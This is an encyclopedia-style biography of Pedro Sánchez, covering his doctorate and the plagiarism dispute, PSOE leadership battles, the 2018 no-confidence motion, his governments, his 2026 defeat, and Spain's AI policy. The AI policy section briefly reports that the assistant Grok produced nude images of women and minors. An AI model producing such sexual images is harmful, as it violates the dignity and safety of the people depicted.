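# Pedro Sánchez: his career as economist, Socialist leader and Prime Minister of Spain

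## Education, doctorate and the fight for the Socialist party, to 2017

Pedro Sánchez, born in Madrid in 1972, is an economist who led Spain's Socialist party from 2014 to 2016 and again from 2017 to 2026. He became Prime Minister in June 2018. His party came second in the general election of 29 November 2026, with 116 seats (Esperanza Murcia, *Pedro Sánchez anuncia su dimisión tras los resultados del 29N*, 2026). He resigned as party leader the next day and will not take up his seat in parliament, according to Europa Press' *Sánchez dimite como secretario general, no recogerá el acta* (2026). As of December 2026, he is caretaker Prime Minister.

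The centre-left Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE) and the conservative People's Party (PP) have between them led every Spanish government since 1982. A Prime Minister needs the backing of the Congress of Deputies, the 350-seat lower house of parliament, in a vote called an investiture. A candidate wins in the first round with an absolute majority of 176, or in the second with more votes in favour than against. Deputies can therefore let a rival govern by abstaining, without voting for him. In 2016 the PSOE nearly split over whether to do this.

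The party's leader is called the secretary-general. Since 2014 the members have chosen the leader by vote, and a congress of delegates then confirms the result. Between congresses the federal committee, a body of almost 300 party officials in 2016, sets the party's line, and a much smaller executive committee runs its daily business.

Spanish voters choose a party's list of candidates and cannot change the names or their order. The party's seats go to the candidates at the top, and when someone gives up a seat, the next person on the list takes it. Sánchez first entered Madrid's city council by filling a vacated seat, and he later entered Congress the same way twice.

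### Training and first posts

Sánchez joined the PSOE in 1993, while still a student, and graduated in economics and business in 1995 from a private college affiliated with the Complutense University of Madrid. After military service he worked for a consulting firm in New York. In 1998 he moved to Brussels, where he worked for the PSOE's delegation to the European Parliament and earned a further degree, in politics and economics, at the Université libre de Bruxelles. He also worked in Bosnia and Herzegovina on the staff of Carlos Westendorp, a Spanish diplomat who was then the international High Representative there. Besides his doctorate, he also has a business leadership qualification from IESE, the business school of the University of Navarra, and a diploma in European monetary integration from the Instituto Ortega y Gasset (2002).

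In 2003 he stood for Madrid's city council at number 23 on the Socialist list, and the party won 21 seats. Two Socialist councillors resigned in 2004 and he joined the council; biographies disagree on whether this happened in May or August. In September 2009 Pedro Solbes, a former finance minister, gave up his seat in Congress and Sánchez took it. He lost the seat in 2011, when he was eleventh on the PSOE's Madrid list and the party won ten seats there. He returned to Congress in January 2013, after Cristina Narbona left for the Nuclear Safety Council.

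From 2008 he also taught economic structure and the history of economic thought at Camilo José Cela University, a private university in Madrid. The same university awarded him his doctorate.

### The thesis

Sánchez enrolled in his doctorate in February 2010, five months after entering Congress, according to La Marea's *Pedro Sánchez* (2015), an inquiry by Sebastiaan Faber, a professor of Hispanic studies at Oberlin College, and an anonymous colleague. He defended the thesis thirty-three months later, on 26 November 2012, a date that Probanza (2018) takes from the education ministry's thesis database. Some biographies say he enrolled after losing his seat in 2011 and finished in eighteen months, but that cannot be right because the defence came only about fourteen months after that term ended.

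The title translates as *Innovations in Spanish Economic Diplomacy: Analysis of the Public Sector (2000–2012)*. Economic diplomacy is the work governments do abroad to support their country's exports, investors and commercial reputation, and the thesis examines what was new in how Spanish public bodies did this during those years. It is descriptive, and covers types of diplomacy, the government's development plans for particular export markets, and the promotion of Spain as a brand. Faber and his colleague examined the book that Sánchez drew from the thesis in 2013 and found a textbook-like survey, full of lists, that summarised existing research from a few secondary works and offered no new theory. When they later read the thesis, they found that its contents were almost identical to the book's, including the misprints in the bibliography.

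They had more to say against the procedure than against the text. Two of the examiners had received their doctorates the year before, from the same university and under the same supervisor as Sánchez, María Isabel Cepeda. One of them, Juan Padilla, had also written articles with Sánchez on the subject of the thesis. The rules allowed this, but it is a poor guarantee of independent scrutiny. Outsiders could hardly check the work either. The thesis was missing from the ministry's database until December 2015, as La Marea's *La ficha de la tesis de Pedro Sánchez ya está publicada* (2015) reported. Readers had to consult a printed copy in the university library, which they could not photograph and could see only with the approval of the PSOE's press team.

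### The plagiarism dispute of 2018

The thesis became a national controversy in September 2018, three months after Sánchez took office as Prime Minister. Reporters had already been looking into the master's degrees of two PP politicians. The conservative newspaper ABC then accused him of copying without attribution from other authors' articles, industry ministry reports, legal texts and articles he had written with colleagues, according to ALnavío's *El poder político español se estremece con sus líderes bajo la lupa*. An ABC editorial quoted in The Irish Times' *Spanish PM threatens legal action over plagiarism claims* called the thesis "a piece of rubbish with no academic value whatsoever". Sánchez called the accusations "outright false", threatened to sue and promised to put the whole text online, Research Professional News reported.

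On 14 September the government published the results of two text-matching programs. Turnitin had found 13% matching text and PlagScan 0.96%. The Prime Minister's office attributed the matches to quotations and compulsory references in a statement, *Doctoral thesis of President of the Government Sánchez easily passes text matching* (2018). Markus Goldbach, PlagScan's chief executive, disputed the claim that his company's software had cleared the thesis. Days later ABC quantified its own accusation, saying that 161 lines had been taken from six texts by other authors. That would be roughly 2% of the thesis, assuming ten to twelve words a line.

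Programs of this kind compare a document with a large store of web pages, articles and student papers, and report how much of its wording also occurs elsewhere. The score counts even properly marked quotations and official titles, but misses copied ideas, translated text and any source not in the database. It also depends heavily on what the operator filters out. In an official opinion on an unrelated doctoral thesis, the Comunidad de Madrid (2021) recorded that Turnitin marked nearly all of one 200-page part as similar to a single source when run without filters, and none of it when run with them.

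The government's figures for Sánchez's thesis also left out every source that accounted for less than 1% of the text. In a thesis of about 90,000 words, that could exclude up to 900 words from any one source.

Two linguists at the University of Murcia, Guirado Aguilar and Cutillas Espinosa (2020), made the most careful published check of the thesis in *Análisis y herramientas para la detección de plagio aplicadas a la tesis*. They ran it through Turnitin and then read the matches themselves, beginning with ten random matching sources that contained 209 matching fragments. Of these, 31 were bibliographic references and 24 were stock phrases such as "Presidente del Gobierno". The other 154 came from sources that were newer than the thesis or that Turnitin could not open. Six of those looked suspicious, so the linguists traced them by other means and found that four were cited correctly and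 two were not.

After checking the remaining sources, they were left with three passages of possible plagiarism. One, of 64 words, follows an article on Spanish brands by Julio Cerviño and Jaime Rivera. Another, of 225 words, reproduces a list of recommendations from an article by Marcela Iglesias and David Molina. The third, of 165 words, credits two foreign scholars but is much closer to a Spanish author's paraphrase of them. The three total 454 words, or 0.5% of the thesis, and each is far too short to pass a 1% filter.

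Guirado Aguilar and Cutillas Espinosa concluded that Sánchez had apparently not acted in bad faith, because he cites the same works elsewhere or names them in a nearby footnote. This conclusion is less certain than their word count, because they also noted swapped synonyms and reordered phrases, which one would expect from someone disguising copied text, but also from someone paraphrasing lazily. An opinion article in La Marea took a harsher view of the Iglesias and Molina list. It applied the Harvard rule that a writer must either quote or paraphrase, and clearly name the source in both cases. A footnote that offers the source as further reading does not meet this rule. The same article objected that Sánchez had reused two of his own published papers in the thesis without citing them, which the Murcia count does not cover. Faber, the thesis's earliest critic, told La Marea in 2018 that it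 was mediocre work examined by a lightweight panel, but not plagiarism.

On this evidence, the thesis contains a few poorly attributed passages, but the case for wholesale copying is weak. Whether a few hundred words (or perhaps four times as many, by ABC's count) count as plagiarism depends on the rule applied, and neither the 13% nor the 0.96% figure helps decide that. ABC based its accusation on its own analysis, not on a ruling by the university, which had given the thesis its top grade, cum laude, in 2012. Sánchez kept the degree. The PP pressed for him to explain himself before the Senate.

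### The members' vote of 2014

The book based on Sánchez's thesis was politically useful to him well before it became a liability. He presented it to a full hall in Madrid in December 2013. Several leading Socialists sat in the front row, including Eduardo Madina, secretary-general of the party's group in Congress, whom Sánchez would defeat seven months later. La Marea's two investigators thought the evening did more to launch Sánchez as a candidate than to launch the book.

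In May 2014 the PSOE took just 23% of the vote in the European Parliament election, and its leader, Alfredo Pérez Rubalcaba, said he would step down. Susana Díaz, president of the Andalusian government and head of the party's largest regional branch, was the favourite to succeed him and hoped to do so unopposed. Eduardo Madina pushed successfully for a ballot of all the members, which the party had never held to choose its leader. Díaz decided not to run and, to stop Madina, put the Andalusian branch behind Sánchez.

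Few people outside the party knew who he was. In a survey at the end of May only 4.4% of Socialist voters named him as their choice, and a poll in the final week before the ballot still had Madina slightly ahead. Both polls surveyed the party's voters, but only its 198,000 members could vote in the ballot. The formal endorsements that candidates had to collect from members were a better guide, and Sánchez handed in 41,338 to Madina's 25,238. On 13 July Sánchez won with 64,116 votes, or 49%, against 36% for Madina and 15% for José Antonio Pérez Tapias, a former deputy for Granada. He had stood for a federal constitution, meant to keep Catalonia in Spain, and for higher welfare spending and more progressive taxes. The overwhelming support of Andalusian members probably helped him more than this programme did.

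The alliance with Díaz did not last. She had reportedly expected him to step aside so that she could be the candidate for Prime Minister in 2015, but he wanted to run himself.

### Refusing Rajoy

At the general election of 20 December 2015 the PSOE won 90 seats, its worst result since Spain's return to democracy in the 1970s. The PP, under Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy, won 123. Podemos, a left-wing party less than two years old, and its allies finished within 1.3 percentage points of the Socialists. A week later the PSOE's federal committee ruled out any pact with the PP and any negotiation with parties that supported a right to self-determination. The second condition excluded the Catalan separatists and Podemos, which had promised Catalonia a referendum. This left Sánchez with very few potential partners. The King still asked him to try to form a government, but he lost two investiture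 votes in March 2016.

The repeat election of 26 June gave the PP 137 seats and the PSOE 85. With allies, Rajoy had 170 votes, six short of a majority, and 180 deputies were against him. If eleven Socialists abstained in a second round, he would win by 170 to 169. Sánchez refused to allow this because he had promised in the campaign not to let the PP govern.

His opponents in the party thought the promise was ruining them. Spain had been without a full government since December. Unless the PSOE let Rajoy govern or found a majority of its own, there would be a third election, and they expected the PP to win it easily and the Socialists to do even worse. Javier Fernández, president of Asturias, called a new election the worst outcome for both the party and the country, and argued that abstaining did not mean supporting Rajoy. Felipe González, Prime Minister from 1982 to 1996, thought the PSOE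 was in no condition to try to form a government. He also said he felt cheated, because Sánchez had told him in June that he would abstain in the second round. Díaz reminded the party how many elections Sánchez had lost.

Sánchez's critics moved against him after the regional elections of 25 September 2016. The Socialists dropped from 16 seats to 9 in the Basque Country and from 18 to 14 in Galicia, and Podemos and its allies outpolled them in both. The critics blamed Sánchez for these results, but the parties that had overtaken the PSOE stood to its left, and it is hard to see how installing a conservative Prime Minister would have won their voters back. In the June general election, too, the party had lost five seats, though its share of the vote rose slightly, from 22.0% to 22.6%. The critics had a stronger argument in Sánchez's lack of a majority in Congress to form a government in Rajoy's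 place.

### The federal committee of 1 October 2016

When the critics demanded his resignation, Sánchez proposed a members' vote on 23 October and a congress soon after, in effect challenging Díaz to stand against him. The critics instead used a party rule that removed the secretary-general if more than half of the executive committee's posts became vacant. On 28 September seventeen of its members resigned together, just enough to reach the threshold. Sánchez did not accept that this removed him. For three days both camps claimed to speak for the PSOE, and each declared the other's decisions void.

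The federal committee met on Saturday 1 October, with a crowd outside the Madrid headquarters shouting "traitors" at the critics as they arrived. The two sides spent hours disputing the agenda and who had the right to vote. Sánchez tried to hold a secret ballot on his congress, but his opponents stopped it, complaining that the ballot box was out of sight and unsupervised. They then gathered signatures from more than half the committee for a motion of censure, which his supporters chairing the meeting refused to admit. Both sides finally accepted a show of hands on the congress, on the understanding that Sánchez would leave if he lost. He lost by 132 to 107 and resigned.

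A caretaker committee under Fernández took over. Three weeks later, on 23 October, the federal committee voted 139 to 96 to let Rajoy govern. It did not consult the party's members. Sánchez, still a deputy, had to either break his promise to the voters or defy the highest body of the party he had led. He gave up his seat on 29 October, hours before the investiture vote. Fifteen Socialist deputies defied the committee and voted against Rajoy, who won comfortably.

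The quarrel had always been about more than Rajoy. Ximo Puig, president of the Valencian region, was among the seventeen who resigned to bring Sánchez down, but he still argued against the abstention afterwards. By the time of the resignations, six of the party's seven regional presidents had turned against Sánchez, partly over strategy and partly because they disliked how he ran the party.

### The members' vote of 2017

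Sánchez began touring the party's local branches in November, driving his own car. More than a thousand people came to the first meeting, in Xirivella near Valencia. He demanded an immediate congress and accused the caretakers of acting as a full leadership when the statutes allowed them only to organise the succession. In a television interview, he blamed Díaz's allies and "financial powers", in particular the owners of the newspaper El País, for pressing him not to seek a pact with Podemos.

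The party's caretaker leadership set the members' vote for May 2017. Díaz's camp had wanted a late date, hoping that Sánchez's support would fade, and for a while it seemed to. Patxi López, a former Basque premier, entered the race in January as a candidate of reconciliation and drew away some of Sánchez's old allies. Former Prime Minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and several regional presidents publicly backed Díaz.

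On 21 May almost 80% of the members voted, against 67% in 2014. Sánchez took 74,805 votes, or 50.2%, Díaz 39.9% and López 9.8%.

The members' choice contrasted with that of the federal committee, which had voted seven months earlier to abstain and let Rajoy take office. The committee consisted of officials, many of whom answered to regional leaders with their own grievances against Sánchez, and it was deciding when another election might be weeks away. By the time the members voted, that danger had passed and Rajoy was in office through a decision on which they had not been consulted. Sánchez made the abstention the centre of his campaign. López had also called it an error, so about 60% of the votes went to candidates who had opposed it. The vote was only partly about the abstention, since members were also choosing between people, and many resented the way Díaz's side had removed an elected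 leader. Díaz lost despite the endorsements of party notables, which had helped Sánchez win in 2014.

A party congress confirmed him as leader in June. He led the opposition without a seat in the Congress of Deputies, and he still had none a year later when a motion of no confidence made him Prime Minister.

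## The 2018 no-confidence motion and eight years in government

The Congress of Deputies can remove a Spanish Prime Minister only by electing a named replacement in the same vote. This procedure, called the constructive motion of no confidence, follows a German model. At least 35 deputies must sign the motion and name their candidate, and at least five days must pass before the vote. The candidate needs an absolute majority, and there is no second round with a lower threshold. If the motion passes, the candidate becomes Prime Minister without a general election. If it fails, its signatories cannot propose another in the same parliamentary session. The Prime Minister cannot dissolve parliament while a motion is pending.

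The candidate in a no-confidence motion does not have to be a deputy, which suited Sánchez, who had no seat and so could not face Mariano Rajoy in the chamber. His party was also losing support in the polls and trailed Citizens, a centre-right party that had led most of them in 2018. A motion entitled him to address Congress without a time limit and could bring him into government without first winning an election. It was still unlikely to succeed, because the PSOE had 84 deputies and all three earlier motions since the return to democracy had failed.

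### From the Gürtel verdict to 180 votes

On 24 May 2018 the National Court published its judgment in the Gürtel affair, a scheme in which companies paid kickbacks for public contracts. The judges found that the PP had profited from the scheme and had run a second, illegal set of accounts since 1989, and that Rajoy had not been truthful as a witness. (In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the finding that the party had profited, but criticised the lower court for treating the party as a participant in crimes for which it had not stood trial.) Sánchez decided on a no-confidence motion within hours, and the PSOE registered it the next day.

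The speaker of Congress, a PP politician, scheduled the debate for 31 May, which gave Sánchez less than a week to negotiate. The short deadline probably helped him. The parties he needed ranged from the Basque separatist left to Catalan conservatives and would have struggled to agree on a programme. With so little time, they only had to decide whether they wanted Rajoy to stay. By 29 May Sánchez had 175 votes, one short of a majority.

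The five deputies of the Basque Nationalist Party (PNV) could supply the votes Sánchez still needed. As recently as 23 May, they had helped Rajoy pass his 2018 budget, by 176 votes to 171, in exchange for money for the Basque Country. They wanted Sánchez to keep that budget, and he agreed, although the PSOE had voted against it. The PNV also suggested that Rajoy resign, which would have ended the motion and might have left the PP in power, but he refused. Meanwhile, Pablo Iglesias, the leader of Podemos, proposed to Citizens that, if Sánchez lost, their two parties should bring a second motion just to force an election. The PNV therefore risked being blamed for saving Rajoy and then seeing him removed anyway.

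On 1 June Congress passed the no-confidence motion by 180 votes to 169, electing Sánchez prime minister. It was the first such motion to succeed in Spain. The votes in favour came from his own 84 deputies, 67 from Unidos Podemos (the alliance of Podemos and the United Left, later renamed Unidas Podemos), 17 from two Catalan pro-independence parties, five from the PNV, four from the Valencian party Compromís, two from the Basque separatists of EH Bildu and one from the Canary Islands. The PP, Citizens and two small regional parties voted against, and one Canarian deputy abstained.

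### Finding a majority

Sánchez had promised a transitional government and then an election, without fixing a date. He formed a cabinet of Socialists and independents. In February 2019, the Catalan parties that had helped elect him joined the right in voting down his budget, and he called an election for April. He never had a majority of his own, and doing better in an election did not always mean doing better in the parliamentary vote to form a government.

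| Decisive vote in Congress | PSOE deputies | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 June 2018, no-confidence motion | 84 | 180 | 169 | 1 |
| 25 July 2019, failed investiture | 123 | 124 | 155 | 67 |
| 7 January 2020, investiture | 120 | 167 | 165 | 18 |
| 16 November 2023, investiture | 121 | 179 | 171 | 0 |

In the election of 28 April 2019 the PSOE won 28.7% of the vote and 123 seats, while the PP fell to 66. Citizens had 57 seats, enough to give Sánchez a majority, but had ruled out a pact with him. Unidas Podemos had 42 and wanted to join the government. Sánchez offered it a deputy premiership and three ministries, but Iglesias insisted on more powers and the talks collapsed. In the decisive July vote only one deputy from outside the PSOE supported Sánchez, and Unidas Podemos abstained.

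The repeat election on 10 November left both parties worse off. The PSOE won 28.0% of the vote and 120 seats, and Unidas Podemos dropped to 35 seats. The far-right party Vox more than doubled its seats, from 24 to 52. In September Sánchez had said he would not have been able to sleep with Podemos in charge of important ministries. Two days after the election, he and Iglesias signed a preliminary coalition agreement. They still needed Republican Left of Catalonia (ERC), a pro-independence party, to abstain, which it agreed to do in return for talks between the Spanish and Catalan governments on Catalonia's future. EH Bildu also abstained, and Sánchez won the investiture by two votes. He formed Spain's first coalition government since the 1930s.

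In May 2023 the Socialists lost heavily in local and regional elections, and Sánchez called a general election for 23 July, months early. The PSOE came second with 31.7% of the vote and 121 seats, behind the PP, now led by Alberto Núñez Feijóo, with 33.1% and 137 seats. Vox won 33 seats, and Sumar, a new left-wing alliance led by the labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, won 31. Feijóo tried first to form a government but won only 172 votes in Congress, because the Basque and Catalan nationalists would not support a government that depended on Vox.

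Sánchez formed a coalition with Sumar and had outside support from ERC, EH Bildu, the PNV and two smaller regional parties, which also gave him 172 votes. The remaining seven deputies belonged to Junts, the party of Carles Puigdemont, who had led Catalonia's attempt to secede in 2017 and then fled to Belgium. Sánchez would have lost by 172 to 178 if they had voted against him, but they voted for him in exchange for an amnesty.

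### The price of the 2023 investiture

The amnesty covers offences connected with the Catalan independence campaign between November 2011 and November 2023. Sánchez had previously opposed an amnesty. The PSOE tabled the bill three days before the investiture vote. Junts helped to defeat the first version in January 2024 because it feared that judges could still pursue its members for terrorism. The parties then amended the bill, and Congress passed it in March by 178 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it, but Congress overrode the Senate on 30 May.

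Sánchez defended the amnesty as a way to restore peaceful relations within Catalonia and between Catalonia and the rest of Spain. He acknowledged that his own situation played a part, telling his party's federal committee that one had to make a virtue of necessity. His opponents argued that he was exempting politicians from the criminal law because he needed their votes, and that this violated equality before the law and the independence of the courts. They also pointed out that nobody who voted Socialist in July 2023 had voted for an amnesty. Demonstrations against it began in October 2023 and continued until May 2024.

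The Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in June 2025, by six votes to four, rejecting the claim that Spain's constitution forbids any amnesty. The complaint about broken promises is political, so no court could settle it. The Supreme Court had refused in July 2024 to apply the law to the embezzlement charge against Puigdemont. The law excludes embezzlement for personal enrichment, and the judges reasoned that he had enriched himself by spending public money, rather than his own, on the 2017 referendum.

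Events in Catalonia gave some support to Sánchez's case for the amnesty. In May 2024 the pro-independence parties lost their majority in the Catalan parliament, and a Socialist, Salvador Illa, became the region's president that August. But the election came before the amnesty took effect, and Sánchez had already pardoned nine jailed separatist leaders in 2021, so it is hard to say how much the amnesty contributed.

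Sánchez did not have a stable majority after his investiture in November 2023. Podemos left the Sumar group within weeks, and Junts broke with the government in October 2025. He never passed a new budget in this term and had to keep extending the one for 2023. He could stay in office because a no-confidence motion, the procedure that had brought him to power, must also elect a new Prime Minister. The PP, Vox and their one ally had 171 votes and needed Junts, which would have had to vote alongside Vox, a party that wanted to ban it. Vox's earlier motions against him, in 2020 and 2023, had won only 52 and 53 votes.

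### The record in office

When Covid-19 reached Spain, the government declared a state of alarm on 14 March 2020 and confined people to their homes. It could do this for fifteen days without Congress, but needed its consent to extend the state of alarm. Vox challenged the confinement, and in July 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled six to five that it was unconstitutional. The majority accepted that the measure served to protect public health, but thought it had suspended freedom of movement instead of limiting it. A suspension required a state of exception, which Congress must authorise in advance. Ministers replied that the lockdown had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, but this did not answer the court's objection to the legal route.

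The economy shrank by about 11% in 2020, while a furlough scheme supported more than three million workers at its peak. The recovery became Sánchez's strongest argument. At his half-yearly press conference in July 2026, he cited a European Commission forecast of 2.6% growth for that year, three times the French rate and four times the German, according to La Moncloa's transcript, *Rueda de prensa del presidente del Gobierno para efectuar un balance* (2026). He also said that renewables had risen from 47% of Spain's generating capacity in 2018 to 72%. The monthly minimum wage rose from €736 in 2018 to €1,184 in 2025. A labour reform that restricted temporary contracts passed in 2022 by a single vote, because a PP deputy voted for it by mistake.

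In an AFP article published by The Straits Times, *Spain’s Pedro Sanchez finally runs out of political lives* (2026), Ana Sofía Cardenal, a political scientist at the Open University of Catalonia, credited Sánchez with policies for people who have the most trouble making ends meet. AFP counted legal euthanasia and wider transgender rights among his main reforms, but found that inflation and housing costs had kept much of the economic growth from improving living standards. Immigration also makes the headline growth figure look better than most households' experience, because a growing population raises total output faster than output per person.

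His government achieved least on housing. A 2023 law allowed regions to cap rents in areas where housing was under pressure, but most regions run by the PP refused to use it. Rent caps do not add homes, and Spain was building far fewer than its new households needed. House prices rose by more than 12% in the year to mid-2025. Feijóo called these years "the term of impossible housing" in the final debate of the 2026 campaign.

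While most European governments were tightening their immigration rules, Sánchez pushed through an exceptional scheme to give undocumented migrants legal status, and presented immigration as a source of growth. In July 2026 more than 70,000 people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, and Vox in particular attacked him fiercely over it.

Sánchez quarrelled openly with the governments of the United States and Israel. At the NATO summit of June 2025 he refused to commit Spain to spending 5% of its GDP on defence, saying that 2.1% would cover its obligations, and Donald Trump threatened to make Spain pay through trade. Sánchez later opposed the war in Iran. Spain recognised a Palestinian state in May 2024, and in 2025 Sánchez accused Israel of genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies, and put an arms embargo on the country into law. Toni Rodon, a political scientist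 at Pompeu Fabra University, told AFP that foreign affairs had been "a kind of safe haven" for Sánchez, one of the few areas where he did not face very strong opposition at home.

### The corruption cases

José Luis Ábalos negotiated for votes for the PSOE in 2018 and opened the no-confidence debate against Rajoy. He then served as transport minister until Sánchez dropped him in 2021. In June 2026 he was sentenced to 24 years in prison, The Straits Times reported. The case concerned bribes on contracts for face masks during the pandemic and began with the arrest of his former adviser, Koldo García, in February 2024.

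Santos Cerdán succeeded Ábalos as the PSOE's organisation secretary, the official who runs the party's internal operations, and negotiated the 2023 agreement with Junts. In June 2025 police investigators reported evidence that he had handled illegal commissions on public works contracts. He resigned, and a Supreme Court judge held him in custody from the end of that month until November, when he was released with the investigation still open. He denies wrongdoing.

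Sánchez apologised to the public in June 2025. He said he had known nothing of Cerdán's alleged conduct and denied that the party had financed itself illegally. The next month, he presented a package of anti-corruption measures. He refused to resign or call an election, arguing that he should not hand the country to the PP and Vox.

In April 2024 a Madrid judge opened a preliminary inquiry into Sánchez's wife, Begoña Gómez, for alleged influence peddling, which she denies. Sánchez called the complaint against her part of a campaign of harassment by the right and cancelled his public duties for five days to consider resigning. He decided to stay in office.

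His opponents asked why he did not hold himself to the standard he had applied to Rajoy. The cases differ in that the Gürtel judges found that the PP itself had profited, whereas the 2026 sentence was against a former minister. But in 2018 Sánchez had held Rajoy politically responsible for the people around him as well as for the party's accounts, and Sánchez himself had chosen both Ábalos and Cerdán to run the PSOE.

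### Defeat in 2026

After failing to pass his housing legislation, Sánchez called a general election for 29 November 2026, about nine months before it was due. Jones (2026), in *Spanish election*, described the early election as a gamble that backfired. The PP won 33.0% of the vote and 134 seats, the PSOE 28.9% and 117 seats, and Vox 16.1% and 52 seats. The PSOE had 116 seats on election night and gained one more when officials added the votes from abroad.

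Both large parties had lost a little ground. Veitía (2026) pointed out in *Spain's PP won fewer seats than in 2023 and now needs Vox* that the PP won three fewer seats than in 2023, when it failed to take power. The strength of their allies had changed more. Vox gained 19 seats, while the Broad Front, the alliance that had replaced Sumar, won only 10 seats. Together the PP and Vox had 186 deputies. Even with the support of every other party in Congress, Sánchez would have had 164.

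On election night Sánchez conceded and said he would lead the opposition, according to Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion* (2026). He resigned as secretary-general the next day, which PBS News' *After election loss, Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez resigns as leader* (2026) presented as the end of an era in which Spain had championed progressive causes. A caretaker committee under Francina Armengol, speaker of the outgoing Congress, now runs the Socialist party until a party congress can choose his successor.

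Verdicts on him differed between home and abroad. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Europe Loses Its Loudest Left-Wing Leader as Spain’s Sanchez Quits* (2026) noted that he was the last centre-left leader of a major euro zone economy. Euronews' *Spain's Pedro Sánchez quits as Socialist leader after brusing election loss* (2026) called him a darling of international progressives, but said his polarising status and anger over the cost of living had weakened his hold on office. Trump said Sánchez had done a terrible job and deserved to lose. On 6 December, Sánchez said his successors would find a much better country than he had received in 2018, and promised an exemplary handover (Corona Gómez, 2026, *Pedro Sánchez reivindica su legado y garantiza un traspaso de poderes ejemplar*).

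Congress had not voted in a new Prime Minister by that date. Feijóo needs Vox to vote for him, because if it abstained, his 134 deputies would face up to 164 opponents. *Feijóo apuesta por una coalición "bien fundamentada" y "estable" con Vox* (Gil Grande, 2026) reports that he hopes to agree on a programme with Vox before the new parliament meets on 23 December, but has ruled out an investiture before 6 January. Meanwhile, Sánchez heads a caretaker government, which can handle day-to-day business and emergencies but cannot send a budget or any other bill to parliament.

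## How AI policy was built into his governments

Spain had no national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) when Sánchez took office in June 2018. Eight years later it had a strategy in its second version, a ministry responsible for AI, a supervisory agency and a family of public language models. It still had no law to punish breaches of the EU's AI rules, because the bill lapsed when Sánchez called the 2026 election. He presented most of the plans himself, while his ministers and their officials drafted and negotiated the rules.

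| Date | Step | Who presented or proposed it | Money or legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Research strategy for AI | Sánchez and Pedro Duque, science minister | No budget of its own |
| July 2020 | Digital Spain 2025 | Sánchez | €70 billion, mostly private, for 2020–22 |
| December 2020 | National AI strategy | Sánchez | €600 million of public money for 2021–23 |
| July 2021 | Charter of Digital Rights | Sánchez | Not binding |
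| August 2023 | Statute of the AI supervisory agency | Nadia Calviño and María Jesús Montero, economy and finance ministers | Royal decree |
| May 2024 | AI strategy 2024 | José Luis Escrivá, digital minister | €1.5 billion |
| January 2025 | ALIA language models | Sánchez | Open models, free to use |
| May 2026 | Bill to apply the EU AI Act | Óscar López, digital minister | Lapsed in October 2026 |

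### From the science ministry to a ministry of its own

The 2019 strategy treated AI mainly as a matter for researchers. Its priorities covered laboratories, training, the transfer of results to companies, and ethics, but nobody in government had AI as a main responsibility.

That changed in January 2020, when Sánchez formed his coalition with Unidas Podemos. He put digital policy under Calviño at the economy ministry and created a state secretariat for digitalisation and AI, one rank below the minister. Carme Artigas, who had founded a data analysis company, ran it until the end of 2023. By then Sánchez had moved digital policy to a separate ministry under Escrivá. López, previously Sánchez's chief of staff, took over that ministry in September 2024.

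The money came largely from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Digital Spain 2025 was a general plan for networks, skills and public services, with AI as one of its ten parts. The government expected €15 billion of the plan's €20 billion in public money to come from the fund. The national AI strategy then became part of the recovery plan that Spain agreed with the European Commission, with about €500 million attached. The €1.5 billion of 2024 was also largely recovery money and came on top of the first €600 million. It was meant to build up computing power and skills, spread AI through companies and the public sector, and keep the technology transparent and responsible.

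The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública reviewed its own record in *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), which counts 20 university chairs in AI for €16 million, five research consortia for €50 million and more than 200 business projects for €105 million. These figures show that the government spent the money, but not whether the projects made anyone more productive. The funding was also temporary. The deadline for meeting the recovery fund's targets passed on 31 August 2026, and Sánchez had no new budget to replace the money.

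### The Charter of Digital Rights

The Charter that Sánchez presented in 2021 has a section on AI, which states that AI systems should not discriminate, that people should be able to understand them, and that anyone affected by an automated decision should be able to challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. The Charter sets out principles for future laws and for interpreting existing ones, but it is not enforceable, so citizens cannot sue under it.

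Law 12/2021, a narrower measure from the same year, went further in practice. It grew out of a dispute over the status of delivery riders and came from Yolanda Díaz's labour ministry rather than the officials in charge of AI. The law gave workers' representatives the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind the algorithms their employer uses in decisions on working conditions, hiring and dismissal.

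### Spain's part in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. For others it mainly requires disclosure, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, from July to December 2023. The presidency bargains with the European Parliament on behalf of all the governments. It can shape a compromise, but the other governments must accept the result. Artigas led the talks, starting from the Commission's April 2021 proposal and a common position that the governments had reached in 2022 under the Czech presidency.

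Two disputes remained. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, while the governments wanted exceptions for the police. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots. The negotiators settled both disputes on 8 December, after some 36 hours of talks over three days. Police may use live recognition for a short list of serious purposes, with prior authorisation. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and, for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks.

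The ministry's *Atlas* lists the "approval" of the Act during the Spanish presidency among the government's results. Spain brokered the political agreement in December 2023, but Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the member states' governments did so in May, both under the Belgian presidency. Closing the deal was still an achievement, because failure would have pushed the hardest questions into the months before a European election.

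When the EU revised the Act in 2026, negotiators agreed on 7 May to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Spain had proposed the bans with French support after Grok, the assistant on the social network X, produced nude images of women and minors, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026).

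### An agency before its law

When the EU reached a deal on its AI Act in December 2023, Spain had already founded the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) to enforce it. The 2022 budget law first provided for the agency, and a law on start-up companies authorised it in December 2022. That same month, the government chose A Coruña, in Galicia, as its seat, under a policy of placing state bodies outside Madrid. The cabinet approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023, while serving as a caretaker government after the July election.

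According to the statute's preamble, in the BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), supervision before the European rules arrived would be voluntary and would work through quality seals, guides and test environments.

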